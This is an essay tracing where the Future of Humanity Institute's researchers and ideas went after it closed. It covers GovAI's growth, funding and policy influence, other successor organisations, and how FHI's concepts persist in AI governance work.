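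Oxford's Jakob Foerster will lead one of two new AI laboratories that a British research council is funding for six years, according to Research Live's *UK funds two AI research labs*. His lab's researchers will try to build systems that learn more efficiently and cope with unfamiliar situations. If they succeed, AI will become more capable, and Forethought will have less time to prepare for it.

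## 2021–2026: What moved elsewhere

Many of the people who left FHI did so before the university closed it. The AI governance team left in 2021, and some of its best-known safety researchers had moved to AI companies by about 2017. In April 2024 only a small staff remained, and they had to look for new jobs.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began partly at Yale, where a group started to study the global politics of AI in 2016. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. He founded GovAI in 2018, and it describes itself as the successor to the Yale group and the FHI programme. Its present director, Ben Garfinkel, dates the centre from the Yale group, so GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its age as ten years.

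FHI wanted such a team because, Sandberg explains, a technical method for making AI safe would not help much unless someone made sure developers used it. In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe turned this worry into questions a political scientist could study. When would governments step in, and when should they? What legal powers could they use to control an AI company? How likely were they to treat AI as a national security matter before anyone had built the most powerful systems, and how would the companies respond? Garfinkel recalls that when the group began, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games. Governments and companies now face several of Dafoe's questions in practice.

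Sandberg writes that the team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions, but the immediate cause was that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior post. The university would not allow Dafoe to hold an Oxford post as well, and GovAI could not remain a university centre without one. Its staff had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly to reduce paperwork, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. A university has good reasons to worry about a professor working for a company in the industry they study. But a team that was happy in the faculty would probably have looked for a new director before leaving.

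The move created a conflict of interest. Dafoe was going to help lead GovAI while working for DeepMind, and the 2018 agenda included the question of when a state should take control of companies like DeepMind. GovAI planned to keep people out of decisions in which they had a clear interest, and to have a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. At the time, it took no money from private companies. Garfinkel has since taken over as director, and Dafoe is now one of GovAI's outside affiliates.

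Effective Ventures was legally responsible for GovAI until November 2024, so 2025 was GovAI's first full year of independence. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as the year before and more than half the total of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to FHI. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak. By November 2026, GovAI's team page listed 60 people.

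GovAI also trains newcomers through three-month fellowships. It took 81 fellows in 2025, according to its annual report, though Garfinkel's introduction to the same report gives 74. It received about 18,000 applications, more than 200 for each place. Roughly 60% of past fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. The people who choose the fellows therefore have a good deal of influence over who enters the field.

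GovAI's researchers advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Markus Anderljung, then GovAI's director of policy and research, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models as a vice-chair. Other staff worked on secondment at the British government's science and technology department and at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. GovAI also advised American officials on how to measure AI's effects on jobs, and planned to open an office in Washington in 2026.

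In November 2025 it held an event in London to mark two years since the first international summit on AI safety. The speakers included a government minister and employees of DeepMind and Anthropic. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and later worked at OpenAI, spoke as the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

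### Fifteen people and thirteen employers

The table below covers fifteen people who appear in the Future of Humanity Institute's list of its key papers, in Ough's history or in Sandberg's report, and for whom a source from 2025 or 2026 gives an employer. Twelve of them worked at FHI or on its AI governance programme. The other three (MacAskill, O'Keefe and Trask) were lead authors on papers in the list. A dash means that the person may never have been on the staff or that their year of departure is uncertain.

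| Person | Left FHI | Recent employer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2024 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Independent research |
| Eric Drexler | 2024 | RAND Europe | Independent research |
| Lewis Hammond | 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Independent research |
| Toby Ord | 2024 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | University |
| Anders Sandberg | 2024 | Mimir Center | Independent research |
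| Allan Dafoe | 2021 | Google DeepMind | Company |
| Ben Garfinkel | 2021 or later | GovAI | Independent research |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | About 2015 | University of Cambridge | University |
| Stuart Armstrong | – | AI safety start-up | Company |
| Jade Leung | – | AI Security Institute | Government |
| Fin Moorhouse | – | Forethought | Independent research |
| Baobao Zhang | – | Syracuse University | University |
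| Will MacAskill | – | Forethought | Independent research |
| Cullen O'Keefe | – | Institute for Law & AI | Independent research |
| Andrew Trask | – | Google DeepMind and OpenMined | Company |

Eight of the fifteen work for independent research organisations, three for universities, three for companies and one for a government. They have thirteen main employers between them, and only Google DeepMind and Forethought employ more than one of them.

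They have moved less far than you might expect from the number of employers. Four work for employers based mainly in London, three in Oxford, two in Cambridge, one in Stockholm and one in Syracuse, New York. The other four are harder to place. Hammond, for example, is also still a doctoral student at Oxford.

This sample is small and far from random. Ten of the fifteen people have recently had a job, board seat or affiliation at GovAI, partly because GovAI publishes what its affiliates do now. The sample therefore probably includes too many people who work on policy and too few of FHI's biologists and junior researchers. It is better evidence of where well-known people went than of where the staff as a whole went.

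The count also leaves out several people who left early and did influential work elsewhere. Jan Leike went to DeepMind and Paul Christiano to OpenAI. In 2024 Leike joined Anthropic, and Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Miles Brundage, lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Owain Evans and Katja Grace set up research groups in Berkeley. Adding these five would shift the count towards AI companies and California.

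Some of FHI's former staff would surely have worked on AI without it, so it doesn't deserve credit for everything they have done since. Ough thinks the world would have invented AI governance anyway, but with even fewer skilled people and a slower response to the dangers. That seems about right, since Dafoe had already started working on the subject at Yale, and governments would have needed advice on regulating AI whether or not anyone at Oxford had prepared for it.

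### Bostrom's company and the Mimir Center

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his start there to 2024 and lists him as founder and principal researcher. A later page for journalists, *Media resources and contact information*, lists him as director of research.

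The company is older. Its entry in Companies House, the official British register, lists one director, Tobias Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI and took up the post on 7 August 2023. The university's investigation of Bostrom ended three days later, and the faculty decided only towards the end of the year not to renew FHI's contracts. Somebody close to the institute was therefore preparing an alternative before that decision. The register does not show whether Bostrom was already involved, but an alternative would have been a sensible precaution after nearly three years of a hiring freeze.

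The initiative shows little public sign of being an institute in the way FHI was. It has announced no large staff and no scholarships. Bostrom's recent papers include a set of propositions about digital minds, written with Carl Shulman, and a working paper called "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". He told Ough that he was "a free man" and in no hurry to return to an institution. He also thinks advanced AI is coming too soon for him to spend years on another book.

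Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new independent institute in Stockholm. Ough expected it to let Sandberg work on as wide a range of subjects as FHI had. The move to Sweden was only partial, since Sandberg also leads research for the superintelligence programme in Oxford's physics department.

### The "FHI of the West"

In April 2024, shortly after FHI closed, Oliver Habryka published *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, in which he asked researchers, founders and donors whether they would join a "spiritual successor" to the institute (Habryka, 2024). Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that maintains the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus called Lighthaven. He later criticised the decision to sell Wytham Abbey.

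Habryka thought that no remaining institution let people study humanity's future in an open-ended way alongside colleagues. Lightcone had buildings and experience of supporting researchers, and it did not answer to a university. He expected he could raise the money but was less sure of finding enough excellent researchers. He accepted that none of Lightcone's staff could match Bostrom as a researcher.

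Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run FHI's Research Scholars Programme, was sympathetic but doubted that anyone should copy the institute closely. For years FHI had been one of the few places where people could seriously discuss these subjects, so anyone interested in them went there. By 2024 they had many other places to go. He also thought that Bostrom's judgement had held the institute together. Bostrom interrupted seminars that had drifted into trivia and turned away keen applicants who would have added only a little. Cotton-Barratt suggested first finding people who could do this, then inviting researchers for a week or two at a time, and creating permanent posts only if the visits went well.

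Cotton-Barratt compared FHI with Constellation, an office in Berkeley for people who work on AI safety. He thought that if somebody arrived with a model of how aliens might build advanced AI, people at Constellation would discuss it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours at a whiteboard, and one of them would promise a first draft of a paper. Someone who worked at Constellation replied that most people there had jobs to do, whereas FHI paid its researchers to follow their own interests. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this mattered but thought the jobs had also changed the culture. He found it easier at FHI to ask whether the risk from AI was real.

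In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Express interest in an FHI of the West*, another reader objected to the name because Lightcone belonged to a Berkeley tradition that had often been close to FHI's thinking but also quite often in tension with it. Habryka agreed that a finished institute should not use the name, and said it was a quick way to convey the idea, like describing the film *Alien* as "Jaws in space".

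No such institute appears to have opened. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a December 2024 appeal for about $3 million, Lightcone described itself as the main provider of infrastructure for people who study rationality and AI safety. It has since worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligent AI might arrive. That work has probably done more to spread ideas about advanced AI than a small new institute could have in the same time, but it does not pay researchers to spend years on questions nobody else has thought of.

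### Who chooses the questions now

FHI looked for important subjects that few people were studying, while GovAI more often starts with a decision that somebody is about to make. For 2026, GovAI expected much of its work on company safety frameworks to deal with new legal requirements from California, New York and the European Union. Its American research follows the AI Action Plan, in which the US government told the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on work.

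GovAI also studies what companies build and promise. After Anthropic made its largest changes yet to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, GovAI published an analysis. When American companies became interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, a GovAI researcher compared the cost of building there and in the United States. The costs were about the same, so the companies probably had other reasons for their interest, such as subsidies or business opportunities.

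University academics take part in this research but seem to have less influence over its timetable. For example, GovAI's Sam Manning worked with several academics on a controlled trial of AI tools for legal work, and they found that the tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most tasks. The finding is useful, but far from the subjects that set FHI apart.

According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Cullen O'Keefe directs research, also combines independent research with consulting for governments, universities and industry. Its staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and its fellowship received nearly ten times as many applications as the year before. Its director, Christoph Winter, gave the European AI Office legal advice on the code of practice that Anderljung was helping to draft.

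In mid-2025, Coefficient Giving closed a team that was meant to decide which catastrophic risks deserved the most attention. The team's last leader wrote in a forum discussion that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The grantmakers in each field knew their subjects better, the leader explained, so the central team mostly helped with their projects and tried to improve how they assessed grants.

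A second team, which studied broader questions about the future, ended later that year because its members left for other jobs. In 2024, Habryka had called it the closest thing to FHI that still existed. Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks now includes little dedicated research, although the former leader says making grants involves much of the same thinking.

This has given more control to the staff responsible for each field. An AI safety grantmaker can judge which AI projects look best, but is not well placed to decide whether some of the money should go to work on pandemics. FHI regularly compared different dangers. Ozzie thinks such comparisons still get too little attention, and it is unclear who else could carry out large projects of this kind.

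### What happened to Oxford's concepts

The terms "existential risk" and "longtermism" do not appear in GovAI's report on 2025. In 2021, GovAI staff still described the people they hoped to support as the longtermist AI governance community. The change may be mostly in presentation, since a labour ministry is unlikely to want advice about the far future. But the research has changed too, and some of it does not depend on a longtermist premise.

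One example is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by GovAI's Luca Righetti. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't measure how much the danger has increased. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. On average, this would cause about 12,000 more deaths a year, or a loss of around $100 billion.

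Those figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 divided by 0.0085), and that each death counts as a loss of about $8 million. Six subject experts and five highly accurate forecasters gave similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. Bostrom and Ord would recognise the method, which multiplies a small probability by a large harm. But the result does not depend on the 10^24 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's argument, so someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to act on it.

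Some of FHI's ideas have survived under other names. In 2020, O'Keefe proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits. GovAI's researchers still write about how countries could share AI's benefits, and in 2025 Manning co-wrote a magazine article on how to share the wealth AI creates.

Some companies' current safety policies also raise a problem closely related to the unilateralist's curse. They allow a company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, on the grounds that one more such model adds little risk. But if every company follows this rule, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them. GovAI's researchers have raised concerns about the practice.

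FHI's vocabulary is still common in Berkeley. Habryka's post quotes a list of FHI concepts that the author often uses, including existential risk, the anthropic shadow, the reversal test and Drexler's account of AI as a collection of services. GovAI and Forethought both write about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. That idea is decades older than FHI, so a shared phrase is not always a sign of Oxford's influence.

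### One funder and many employers

These people have different employers but may still form a single authority, because they learned to think about AI in the same few places and many still depend on the same donors. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, and over $170,000 from EA Funds. Open Philanthropy gave roughly four-fifths of that total. GovAI's 2025 report lists Coefficient Giving first among its funders, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but does not say how much each gave.

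The personal ties are also close. Michael Aird, who directs Longview's AI programme, is a GovAI affiliate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner sit on GovAI's board, as Ord did until recently. Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that also received large grants from Open Philanthropy. These people can disagree about a lot and still agree on which questions are serious.

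However, Google DeepMind, the British government and Syracuse University do not need Coefficient Giving's money, and their aims differ. Dafoe's employer, DeepMind, has to release models that sell, while Leung works for the government's AI Security Institute, which has to find out whether such models are dangerous. If a company wants to weaken a safeguard because a competitor has none, an official at the institute has good reason to object. Even if both sides first met the problem in Dafoe's agenda, neither could settle the disagreement by appealing to what people at FHI used to think.

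They are not fully separate. Four of GovAI's 26 affiliates work at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI or Anthropic, so one company has much closer contact with GovAI's researchers than its main competitors do. People also move between the two sides. Leung went from OpenAI to the government, and former GovAI fellows have taken jobs at both DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. An official who may later want a job at an AI company has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

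Working for different employers makes these people more likely to reach different answers, but does less to widen the range of questions they study. DeepMind and the AI Security Institute both need to know how dangerous a model is, but neither has much reason to pay someone to study whether a safe but stagnant civilisation would be a catastrophe, or how to weigh people now alive against those who might live in a million years. That work still depends mostly on universities and donors.

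If Coefficient Giving cut its grants sharply, Dafoe and Leung would keep their jobs, but GovAI and similar groups might have to shrink. Those groups are among the few that can criticise both companies and governments without working for either.
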